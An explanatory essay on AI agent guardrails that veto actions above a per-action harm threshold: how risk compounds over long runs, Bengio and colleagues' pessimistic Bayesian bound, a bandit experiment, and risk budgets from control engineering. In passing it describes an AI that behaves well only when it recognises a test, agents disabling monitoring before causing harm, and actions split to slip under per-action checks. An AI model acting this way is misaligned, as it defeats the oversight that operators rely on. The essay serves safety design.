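# How Per-Action Harm Thresholds Compound over Long Agent Trajectories

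## How small risks per action add up

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages, often in long sequences with little human attention to any single step. A common proposal for keeping such agents safe is to put a guardrail between the agent and the outside world. The guardrail estimates the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this veto rule as a route to probabilistic safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate mobile phones. Every proposed action gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent abstains if the score is above the threshold.

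A similar check is already in wide use. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model reviews each of the riskier actions before it runs and decides whether to block it (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The model gives a yes-or-no answer rather than an explicit probability, but it still judges one action at a time. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

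The people who deploy an agent mostly care whether anything terrible happens over the whole run, and a risk small enough to accept once may be large after ten thousand repetitions. Every proposed remedy has to account for this accumulation. The proposals include more cautious estimates, a fixed limit on total risk for the run, checks on whole plans, weighing risk against benefit, and deferring to a way of acting that people already trust.

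A software agent might spend a few days reworking a company's billing system and perform 10,000 actions, such as reading files, editing code, running tests and occasionally touching a live database. In this example, harm means permanently destroying customer records, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of doing so is above one in a thousand. Runs of this length exist. *Kimi K2.6*, a model announcement from Moonshot AI, reports a coding run that took more than 4,000 tool calls over 12 hours. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system at the software company Cursor in which thousands of agents made 10 million tool calls in a week while building a web browser.

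### Getting through every action unharmed

The trajectory is the whole sequence of the agent's actions and their results, and T is the number of actions in it. The per-action threshold, c, is the highest estimated probability of harm at which the guardrail allows an action; here c = 0.001. The hazard of action t, h_t, is the probability that harm occurs at action t, given everything that has happened so far and that no harm has occurred yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that harm occurs at least once over the trajectory.

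We assume for now that the guardrail's estimates equal the true hazards. In practice they won't, and the errors are a large subject of their own. We also assume that when the guardrail blocks an action, the agent has a safe alternative, such as doing nothing.

To finish unharmed, the agent has to get through action 1, then action 2 given that it got through action 1, and so on. The chain rule of probability multiplies these together:

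P(no harm in T actions) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

The veto rule keeps each h_t at or below c, so each factor 1 − h_t is at least 1 − c and the product is at least (1 − c)^T. Cumulative risk is therefore at most 1 − (1 − c)^T.

The product above holds however the steps depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives both this general form and the familiar p^N, for N steps that each succeed independently with probability p. The paper also points out that a hazard depends on the path that led to it, and an agent that adapts to what it finds has many possible paths. The h_t in the product is an average over all the paths that reach action t without harm. Since the veto rule caps the hazard on every path, it caps the average too, so the bound holds whatever the agent does in response to earlier results.

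Cumulative risk when every hazard sits exactly at the same value:

| Hazard of each action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The second row shows the billing agent. Its guardrail can block every action with more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm and still allow a series of actions that is almost certain to lose the records. The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when per-action risks are small, cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the product T × c. When T × c is well below 1, it roughly equals the cumulative risk. At 1 the risk is about 63%, and at 10 harm is almost certain.

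A constant hazard also implies a half-life, the number of actions after which the chance of at least one disaster reaches 50%. Ord (2025) used this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to describe how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. At a hazard of 0.001 per action, the half-life is 693 actions. An operator who will tolerate only a 1% chance of disaster can allow only ten, because the eleventh takes the cumulative risk past 1%.

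To keep cumulative risk at or below ε, the per-action threshold c can be at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/T), which is nearly ε/T when ε is small. For a 1% total over 10,000 actions, that is about one in a million, a thousand times stricter than the billing agent's original threshold. Probably no current guardrail can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk, and a threshold that strict would presumably block a good deal of useful work.

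Safety figures quoted per action can hide how often whole runs contain harm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. One gate was tuned to limit a per-action rate of harm, calculated by dividing each harmful event by the number of actions the gate had permitted. The gate kept that rate within its limit, but the share of runs containing harm exceeded the limit. At three of the four reported settings, that share was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of runs). The comparison is not clean, because this gate also saw less of each run's history than its rivals did. Still, dividing one harmful event by a large number of permitted actions always gives a low rate.

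### When risks share a cause

Some guardrails cannot condition on the history, because they evaluate each action by itself or cannot detect whether harm has already occurred. Anthropic's classifier, as first designed, read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, which could contain planted instructions. Such a guardrail can at best estimate an unconditional probability of harm at each action, averaged over everything that might have happened earlier. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the events are independent.

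The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, needs no such condition: the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each action has an unconditional probability of harm of at most c, cumulative risk is at most Tc. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) builds on the same inequality in planning for aircraft and spacecraft. A passenger might accept a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone at any point in the flight, and the planner has to turn that limit into many smaller ones. For 100 actions at c = 0.001, the union bound gives 10%, slightly above the 9.5% in the table. For 10,000 actions it gives 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

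The gap between the actual cumulative risk and the bound depends on how the harms overlap. If each of T actions has the same unconditional probability of harm, p, the cumulative risk can be anywhere from p, if the harms always occur together, to Tp, if no two ever do. When Tp exceeds 1, the upper limit is 1.

If each of 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over the whole run can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the risks are related. Suppose an agent believes it is working on a test copy of a database, but there is a 0.1% chance that the database is live. Every action destroys records if the database is live, and none does otherwise, so the whole run also has a 0.1% chance of harm. Now suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 commands triggers a deletion and nobody knows which. Each command still has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, but the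 full run is certain to cause it. If the risks are independent, the chance of harm over the run is 63%.

The hazards in these two cases differ from the second action on. With the database that might be live, the hazard is 0.001 at the first action and zero after that, because one harmless action proves that the database is the test copy. With the hidden command, the hazard starts at 1/1,000, rises to 1/999 at the second command, reaches 1/500 halfway through and is 1 at the last. A guardrail that updated on the history would stop the agent at the second command, because the hazard would then be above the threshold. A guardrail that kept using the original figure of 0.001 would approve every command, including the harmful one. The chain-rule bound depends on conditioning on the history, so a guardrail that doesn't do this can rely only on the union bound.

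Most evidence on real agents' behavior concerns mistakes and failed tasks, so it bears on harm only indirectly. Much of it suggests that one mistake makes another more likely. Wang and colleagues collect several such results. Edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap. In a design that held the model and the task fixed, an unusual tool call raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be unusual.

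*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if steps were independent, but on average its ten models did better than independence would predict. Their average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, whereas independent steps would give about 34% (76.3% to the fourth power). One model, Qwen3 30B, did fall faster, from 75.8% to 22.2% against a predicted 33.0%, but it looks unrepresentative.

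Whether the hazard rises or falls within a single run is harder still to establish. Ord has since revised the constant-hazard claim and now thinks agents' hazards decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. The same curve can arise when the hazard is constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others, or even when the hazard rises within each task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The veto rule's bound holds for hazards of any shape, but the shape matters when someone tests an agent for 100 actions and extrapolates to 10,000.

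### The threshold is only a ceiling

The billing agent's risk of over 99.99% is the worst case the rule allows, in which every action has a hazard equal to the threshold. The actual risk depends on the hazards of the actions the agent takes. When each hazard is small, the risk is close to 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the hazards. If H is also well below 1, the risk is roughly H.

Most of what agents do today is fairly innocuous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the billing agent's 10,000 actions would be irreversible. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that each of those 80 has a hazard of one in ten thousand and each of the other 9,920 has a hazard of one in ten million. The hazards then sum to about 0.009 and the cumulative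 risk is 0.9%, even though the per-action threshold of 0.001 would permit near-certain harm. If each of the 80 were at that threshold instead, the cumulative risk would be 7.8%.

Nearly all of the risk comes from those 80 actions, and the threshold can only allow all of them or block all of them, because each carries the same risk of one in ten thousand. Cutting c from 0.001 to 0.0002 would change nothing. Cutting it to 0.00005 would block all 80, and the agent could no longer do the irreversible part of its job.

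It is debatable how reassuring the gap between the ceiling and the realised risk should be. In Anthropic's study, a Claude model judged the risk of each call in isolation, so the 0.8% cannot reflect the calls' combined risk. Agents can also be expected to drift towards the ceiling. Ono and colleagues note that an optimised plan typically runs close to its constraints, as when the shortest flight path passes near a storm. For an agent under pressure to finish quickly, the fastest permitted action may likewise often be one just under the threshold. The veto rule does not guarantee a low realised risk, which depends on the particular agent and its work.

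The rule also doesn't define what counts as one action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions. Only two of them, renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. Counting 98 actions or 2 gives very different ceilings for the same run. How actions are counted can also determine whether the guardrail blocks anything. An operation with a hazard of 0.005 fails a check at 0.001, but the same operation split into ten steps with a hazard of 0.0005 each passes all ten checks at nearly the same total risk. Anthropic's classifier prevents one form of this splitting by treating commands chained on one line as a single action.

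### Harm that ends the run and harm that recurs

Cumulative risk is the right quantity to use when one harm is enough to ruin everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls irreparable errors catastrophes and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The lost customer records are a similar case, because once they are gone, it makes little difference how well the remaining actions go.

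A lot of damage can be repaired. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, since developers can review those edits through version control. Lin found that requiring fully correct code at every commit slowed Cursor's system badly. When the developers tolerated some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed small and steady. At least one error was effectively certain over 10 million tool calls, but this was little cause for concern.

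For harm that recurs and can be repaired, the expected number of harms is usually a better guide. It equals the sum of the unconditional probabilities, whatever the dependence between them, so the veto rule limits it to Tc. For 10,000 actions at c = 0.001, the limit is ten, which is informative as a number of expected harms but useless as a limit on probability. But if the agent with the possibly live database took 10,000 actions, the expected number of harmful ones would also be ten, even though there would be a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of ten thousand. Ono and colleagues note that, in general, a limit on expected cost does not limit the probability of a violation.

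Some errors fall between these and do no lasting damage if someone catches them in time. Wang and colleagues model such errors by treating a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten survive. The numbers are illustrative, but the risk of final failure can depend heavily on what happens after an error. Yu and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts a harm even if the agent later repairs it, and they note that crediting repairs would require a different measure. Counting repaired harms seems right for a leaked password but would be absurd for a broken test suite.

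### Harm now and harm made likelier

The hazard h_t includes only harm that occurs at action t, but many actions that do no immediate harm make later harm more likely. Suppose the billing agent deletes an old backup at action 2,000 to free disk space. The deletion loses no customer records, so its hazard is zero. At action 7,000, the agent is about to run a database migration that has a 1% chance of failing. Someone could have used the backup to repair a failed migration in an afternoon. Because the agent deleted it, a failure would permanently destroy the records, and the migration's hazard is 0.01.

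The chain-rule bound can handle the migration itself. The migration's hazard depends on the history, so a guardrail that accounts for the missing backup blocks the agent at action 7,000. But the backup is still missing, and if the ageing disk might fail at any moment, even doing nothing carries some hazard. If that hazard exceeds c, the agent has no permitted option left. The assumption that abstention is safe no longer holds, because of a decision made 5,000 actions earlier.

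*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail that tries to predict where a trajectory is heading, distinguishes actions that are hazardous at the current step from those that look benign at that step but contribute to a hazardous outcome later. It defines the first hazard step as the earliest one whose proposed action would itself trigger the hazardous outcome. For the billing agent, that step is the migration, although the mistake was the deletion.

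Descriptions of the veto rule often leave unclear which probability the rule uses. Bengio and colleagues write of the probability of "future harm" resulting from an action, but their worked example scores only the state that immediately follows it. If the estimate covers only that next state, risks compound as in the table. If it covered all harm until the end of the run, including harm from the agent's own later choices, passing the check at the first action would already limit cumulative risk to c, and the risks would not compound.

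That second reading requires the guardrail to forecast 10,000 actions before the first one happens. It also means that adding up estimates across actions would double-count harm, because the estimates for the deletion and the migration would both include the same lost records. Most testing has addressed the easier question. *SafePred* (2026), which presents another predictive guardrail, argues that existing benchmarks mainly cover immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a guardrail would have stopped the agent from deleting the backup.

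## Screening each action with a cautious estimate

The calculations so far assumed that the guardrail's estimates were exact. A real guardrail works from limited evidence, and when it underestimates a hazard, it may allow an action it should have blocked. One response is to make every estimate deliberately pessimistic. If no estimate falls below the true hazard, every action that passes the check has a hazard of at most c, however limited the evidence.

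Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, and his colleagues have developed this idea furthest. They presented the mathematics at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, building on a result from Cohen and Hutter's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The "Bayesian oracle" of their title is an idealised guardrail that calculates probabilities perfectly but isn't told which account of the world is true.

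### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the data equally well and exactly one is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will cause harm. Averaging the estimates can understate the risk, because the other members may pull the average below the correct member's estimate. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it uses the highest estimate, since that is at least as high as the correct member's.

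Some theories are more credible than others, so each one has a weight. The prior is a theory's weight before any observations. After each observation, the oracle multiplies every theory's weight by the probability that the theory assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. A theory loses weight if it keeps assigning lower probabilities to what happens than the other theories do.

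Suppose the billing agent proposes to delete an old-looking table. The guardrail assigns 99.9% posterior probability to the theory that the table is a leftover copy, under which the deletion has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of destroying customer records. It assigns the other 0.1% to the theory that the table is the only copy, under which the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 0.0006, which is below the threshold c = 0.001, so a guardrail that averages allows the deletion. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory gets 0.5 and blocks it.

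If the prior weights are right, meaning that theories with a weight of 0.1% turn out true one time in a thousand, the average is exactly the hazard to use in the chain rule. But it is hard to see how anyone would check the weights of theories about rare disasters. And if this table is the only copy, the company faces a hazard of 0.5, whatever the average was.

Pessimism also needs a limit, because a guardrail that tested each action against every conceivable theory would block everything. Someone can always invent a theory in which reading a file destroys the records. The set of theories has to be small enough to let the agent work, while still including the true one at every step of the run.

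### Keeping the true theory in the set

The problem is easier if the observations are independent draws from a process that never changes. The posterior then converges on the true theory, so after enough data no rival has a larger posterior. From that point, the guardrail can use the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. A rival can have the largest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, so the estimate the guardrail uses is never lower than the true theory's.

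This version isn't much use for agents, because the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough and an agent's actions change what it observes next. When the data changes in this way, the true theory may never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues instead show that its probability is unlikely ever to fall very far.

The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, W. If the truth has a posterior of 0.5, W is 2, and if its posterior drops to 0.01, W is 100. Call the probability that the true theory gave to an observation p, and the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to it m. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p/m, so it multiplies W by m/p. The expected value of W after the next observation weights each possible outcome by p, because the true theory describes how the data arise:

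expected next W = W × (sum over outcomes of p × m/p) = W × (sum over outcomes of m) ≤ W

The p's cancel and the m's sum to at most 1, so W does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. For example, suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.5 and gives a software test a 50% chance of failing, while its only rival gives a 90% chance. The average prediction is then 70%. If the test fails, W rises from 2 to 2.8 and the truth's posterior drops to 0.36, so a single observation can mislead the guardrail. If the test passes, W falls to 1.2 and the posterior rises to 0.83. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average W after the test is still 2.

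The next step uses Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. A non-negative process that does not rise on average has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share that never gains value on average had a better than 1% chance of some day reaching 100 times its price, an investor could buy it, wait for that day and make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. Now let δ be the chance of failure that the operator will accept, and set k to 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, W never reaches 1/δ times its starting value, which means that:

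posterior of the true theory > δ × prior of the true theory, at every step

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is also 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior stays above one in ten thousand forever.

In general, this bound is close to the best possible. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories. The first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under the other, and both theories predict fair coin flips after that. So with probability δ the first observation is a 1, and the true theory's posterior drops to about δ times its prior if that prior was small. The posterior never recovers, because both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations.

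To build its plausible set, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The set is finite even if there are infinitely many theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The billing agent's guardrail would drop the only-copy theory, whose posterior is 0.1%, if α were 0.01, and keep it if α were 0.0001.

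The harm bound follows at once. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's:

true hazard of the action ≤ highest hazard that any theory in the plausible set gives it

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step and for every action the agent could propose, even if the agent studies the whole history before choosing an action.

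A cruder bound doesn't require a plausible set. It divides the largest product of any theory's posterior and predicted harm by δ times the prior of the true theory. If δ and that prior are both 1%, this means multiplying by 10,000, and the result will often exceed 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

### One failure probability for the whole run

This result is valuable for long runs because it covers every step at once. Under the Bayesian bound, there is at most a 1% chance that even one estimate in the entire run is too low, whether the run has 10,000 actions or ten million. If each estimate instead had its own 1% chance of being too low, about a hundred would be too low over the billing agent's 10,000 actions, and some of those could concern the live database.

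The threshold is a different matter. Until the true theory drops out of the plausible set, every allowed action has a true hazard of at most c, and hazards of that size compound exactly as before. Putting the two parts together:

cumulative risk ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − c)^T

Only the first term is free of T. With δ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the limit for 10,000 actions is above 1 and therefore says nothing. With c at one in a million, the limit is about 2%, half of it from possible estimation failure and half from the threshold. (If the guardrail's observations don't reveal whether harm has already happened, the union bound applies and the second part becomes Tc.)

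Pessimistic estimates probably exceed the true hazards in most cases, so the real risk should usually be well below this limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that, though, because the most pessimistic theory in the set may be the true one.

The 1% also applies only to a single stream of data. If a thousand companies each run an agent with its own guardrail and its own history, we can expect up to ten of those guardrails to exclude the true hypothesis at some point.

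The natural fix is to lower c as runs get longer, but this can make a pessimistic guardrail block harmless actions. At a threshold of one in a million, an action passes only if its chance of harm is that low under every theory in the plausible set. Suppose a certain command is in fact harmless, but a rival theory gives it a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying records. It would take roughly 920,000 uneventful uses to cut the rival's weight by a factor of 10,000 relative to the true theory's, and the guardrail would block those uses while the rival stayed in the set. Other evidence, such as the command's source code, might settle the question much faster. Without it, the guardrail could keep blocking the command indefinitely.

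Pessimism of this kind can give a guarantee that does not weaken with T, but only if it applies to more than single actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that takes the most probable models of the world, up to a fixed share of the posterior, and follows the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. When unsure, it can defer to a mentor. They prove that, for a broad class of events, the agent can be made pessimistic enough that, with arbitrarily high probability, it never in its lifetime causes an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to specify the event in advance. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable. It has to evaluate whole policies in every one of those models, which takes much more computation than checking the next action.

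### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in a small simulated bandit, where a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. A bandit is a game with a set of slot-machine levers, or arms, that pay out different amounts. This one has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the program picks at random for each episode and shows to the agent. The program also draws a hidden list of which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each payout varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. Because arms share features, the agent learns something about the others when it pulls one.

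If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise an episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this limit to mimic a user whose profits conflict with safety. An arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion on half of its pulls, and one that averages two points less does so on about 2%. The agent picks arms at random, favoring those it expects to give high rewards, and the guardrail removes any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds c. If the guardrail removes all ten arms, the episode also ends.

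They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at various thresholds:

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm under the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | Posterior-weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Plausible set | Highest estimate in the set | Anything from frequent deaths to almost no permitted pulls, depending on α |
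| Rule for independent data | Estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, like the plausible set with a low α |

The cheating guardrail's results matter most for long trajectories. It had access to the hidden list, so its estimates contained no error, yet at a threshold of 0.1 the agent still died in many episodes. According to a footnote, if every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of dying within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. Better estimates can't help here, because the guardrail already applied its threshold correctly. To hold the risk of death to 10% per episode, the threshold c would have to be about 0.004.

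The plausible-set guardrail's results depended almost entirely on α. With α close to 1, the set shrank towards the single most probable theory, so the guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. Rejecting fewer arms increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent died so early and so often that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the set contained many theories, and for almost any arm at least one of them predicted an explosion. The guardrail therefore rejected nearly every arm, even at the higher thresholds, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward.

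In between, the plausible set did about as well as plain averaging despite its added complexity, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The game favors averaging because the program draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the averaged estimates are as well calibrated as possible. Pessimism is useful when the prior weights are wrong, which the experiment doesn't test.

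The proof also guarantees little for most of the settings. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so α has to be below 1/1,024 for the theorem to guarantee anything, and below about 0.00005 for a δ of 5%. In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random with no rejections and no deaths, and Bengio and colleagues checked how often the set's highest estimate was above the true hazard. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But the good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true hazard of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Anyone who validates a guardrail by the share of its estimates that err on the safe side could easily miss these underestimates.

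### Why check every action

The usual alternative to a check at run time is to test the agent before deployment. Bengio calls such tests spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. They can show that something is wrong, but passing them is weak evidence of safety, because deployment may differ from the test and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A guardrail only has to determine whether one particular action is safe in one particular situation, which should be much easier than establishing that the agent is safe across the astronomically large number of possible situations.

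The guardrail also doesn't need to understand the agent's plan. Even if the billing agent is 3,000 actions into an obscure scheme, the guardrail only has to bound the hazard of action 3,001, given the history so far. It can treat the agent as a black box, and the proof makes no assumption about the agent's motives. Bengio's rule in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* is that if any plausible hypothesis predicts that an action will cause major harm, the AI should not take it. The correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so if none predicts harm, the action is safe.

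Another advantage is that the predictor needs no goals. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a prediction of harm is enough to block an action, so a system without goals can guard an untrusted agent. He sees this as the first practical step of his programme, well short of the full answer. LawZero plans to use its predictor this way on other developers' frontier systems. It would examine their actions, responses and history and block whatever it predicts will cause harm.

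More computing power should improve such a guardrail, since it brings the approximate posterior closer to the exact one without requiring new data. In most accounts of catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, more computing power increases the risk.

The plausible set has an advantage over averaging that the bandit doesn't show. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and a second describes when the monitoring system records harm. As long as the monitoring works, both theories predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay where the prior put them, however much data arrives. They disagree about an action that disables the monitoring and then destroys the records. An averaging guardrail may give most of its weight to the second theory, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. If α is low enough, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the first recording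 failure. If tampering also counts as harm under the true theory, a guardrail that uses the plausible set can block the first attempt.

### What has to hold

The proof requires the true theory to have a positive prior. Without this, the posterior can fail to converge, as Bengio and colleagues show with a fair coin. Suppose the guardrail has only two theories, with equal prior odds, one that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and one that it lands tails 90% of the time. Each flip multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one theory or the other. When heads are five ahead, the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of the first theory. Later, tails will be five ahead, and the odds will favour the second just as strongly. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

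Bengio's suggested prior treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives a program that takes L bits to write down a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Nearly any true theory then has a positive prior, but α has to be smaller than δ times that prior, which can be tiny. A theory that takes 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text, has a prior of around 10^(−30), and a full account of a company's billing system would be vastly longer. Bengio's partial answer is that existing human theories can be described briefly, because a hypothesis can refer to a scientific paper or an encyclopedia entry. Even so, nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so nobody can confirm that a given α is small enough. In practice an operator would have to choose α by judgement, and that choice makes a large difference in the bandit.

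The method also requires computing the posterior. The bandit has 1,024 theories, few enough for exact calculation. For the real world, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities directly. A second search has to find the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action, and they expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. Complete theories of the world are also too large to handle, so the bounds would have to work with partial ones, much as a cautious person imagines a few specific ways a decision could go wrong.

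Wrongly treating a far-fetched hypothesis as plausible only makes the guardrail too cautious, but if the network misses a plausible hypothesis, it can be confidently wrong about harm, which Bengio regards as the serious danger. Drawing samples from the network won't reveal the gap, because it almost never produces the missing hypothesis. Training it on the entire scientific literature might at least limit the gaps to hypotheses that humans have also missed. The proof does not cover an agent that searches for such gaps and exploits them.

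Bengio and colleagues are open about how much they assume. One of them, introducing the paper on an online forum, expected most readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed. The same post described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. That seems fair, because the theorem shows that pessimism about the right set of theories would be enough to bound each hazard, but leaves open whether anyone can build a guardrail that has that set.

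Finally, the guardrail needs a definition of harm. The theorem works for any event that either happens or doesn't, but it assumes the data contain information about that event. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work. Many proposals for provably safe AI require a mathematical formula for harm, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours is essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society. He proposes instead to state the harm in ordinary language and let the posterior cover its possible meanings. If "destroying customer records" might include overwriting an address with a newer one, a theory with that reading stays in the set and the guardrail blocks the update. Vague wording therefore leads to more refusals, which is safer but could halt ordinary work.

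Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still leave human designers to define the harmful event. They say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Their newer guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds one, and they set a separate limit on the risk of the whole deployment. The comparison makes sense for the billing agent with the ageing disk, which faces some hazard whatever it does. But it assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. They say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding is itself risky, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

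## Sharing a fixed total of risk among actions

Even with cautious estimates, a limit on each action still lets risks just below it compound. Another view is that the limit should apply to the whole run. A company might accept a 1% chance of losing its customer records over the entire billing job, and the guardrail would use that figure to calculate how much risk to allow for each action. The 1% is the risk budget, ε, and every allowed action uses part of it.

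### Risk allocation in control engineering

Control engineers have worked this way for years because they can't plan for zero risk, since a strong enough gust can push any vehicle off its route. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, by Ono and Williams, therefore limits the probability of breaking any constraint over the whole planning period and looks for the best plan within that limit. *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) tests the approach on depth planning for an autonomous underwater vehicle, using a program that decides both how to divide the risk and how to steer.

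Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing car. The driver wants the fastest path to the goal with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. A safety margin of the same width everywhere would satisfy the limit, but a good driver cuts close to the wall at the corner, where this saves time, and stays well clear of it on the straight, where going closer gains nothing. The good driver's path is faster and can have the same total risk.

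In symbols, suppose a plan has N ways to fail, such as hitting a particular obstacle at a particular step. The planner gives failure i its own limit δ_i and requires that

δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_N ≤ ε

If the limits sum to at most ε and the probability of each failure is within its own limit, then by the union bound the probability of at least one failure is also at most ε. The planner can therefore choose the limits together with the route. Ono and colleagues assume that position errors follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, so each limit translates into an exact distance. A 1% limit requires a margin of 2.3 standard deviations, a 0.1% limit 3.1 and a 0.01% limit 3.7. Where there is room, the planner can cut a risk tenfold by widening the margin only slightly.

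They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to get past a randomly placed obstacle in ten steps with at most a 1% chance of failure. The table gives averages over 100 placements. Cost measures how hard the vehicle had to accelerate and steer.

| How the planner divided the 1% | Chance of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 seconds |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 seconds |

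Dividing the permitted risk equally among the ten steps left about 98% of it unused, presumably because the vehicle was near the obstacle for only a few of them. The optimised plan had a lower objective value in all 100 placements, though only by about 8% on average. The gain could be much larger for software agents, because altering a live database is many orders of magnitude riskier than reading a file.

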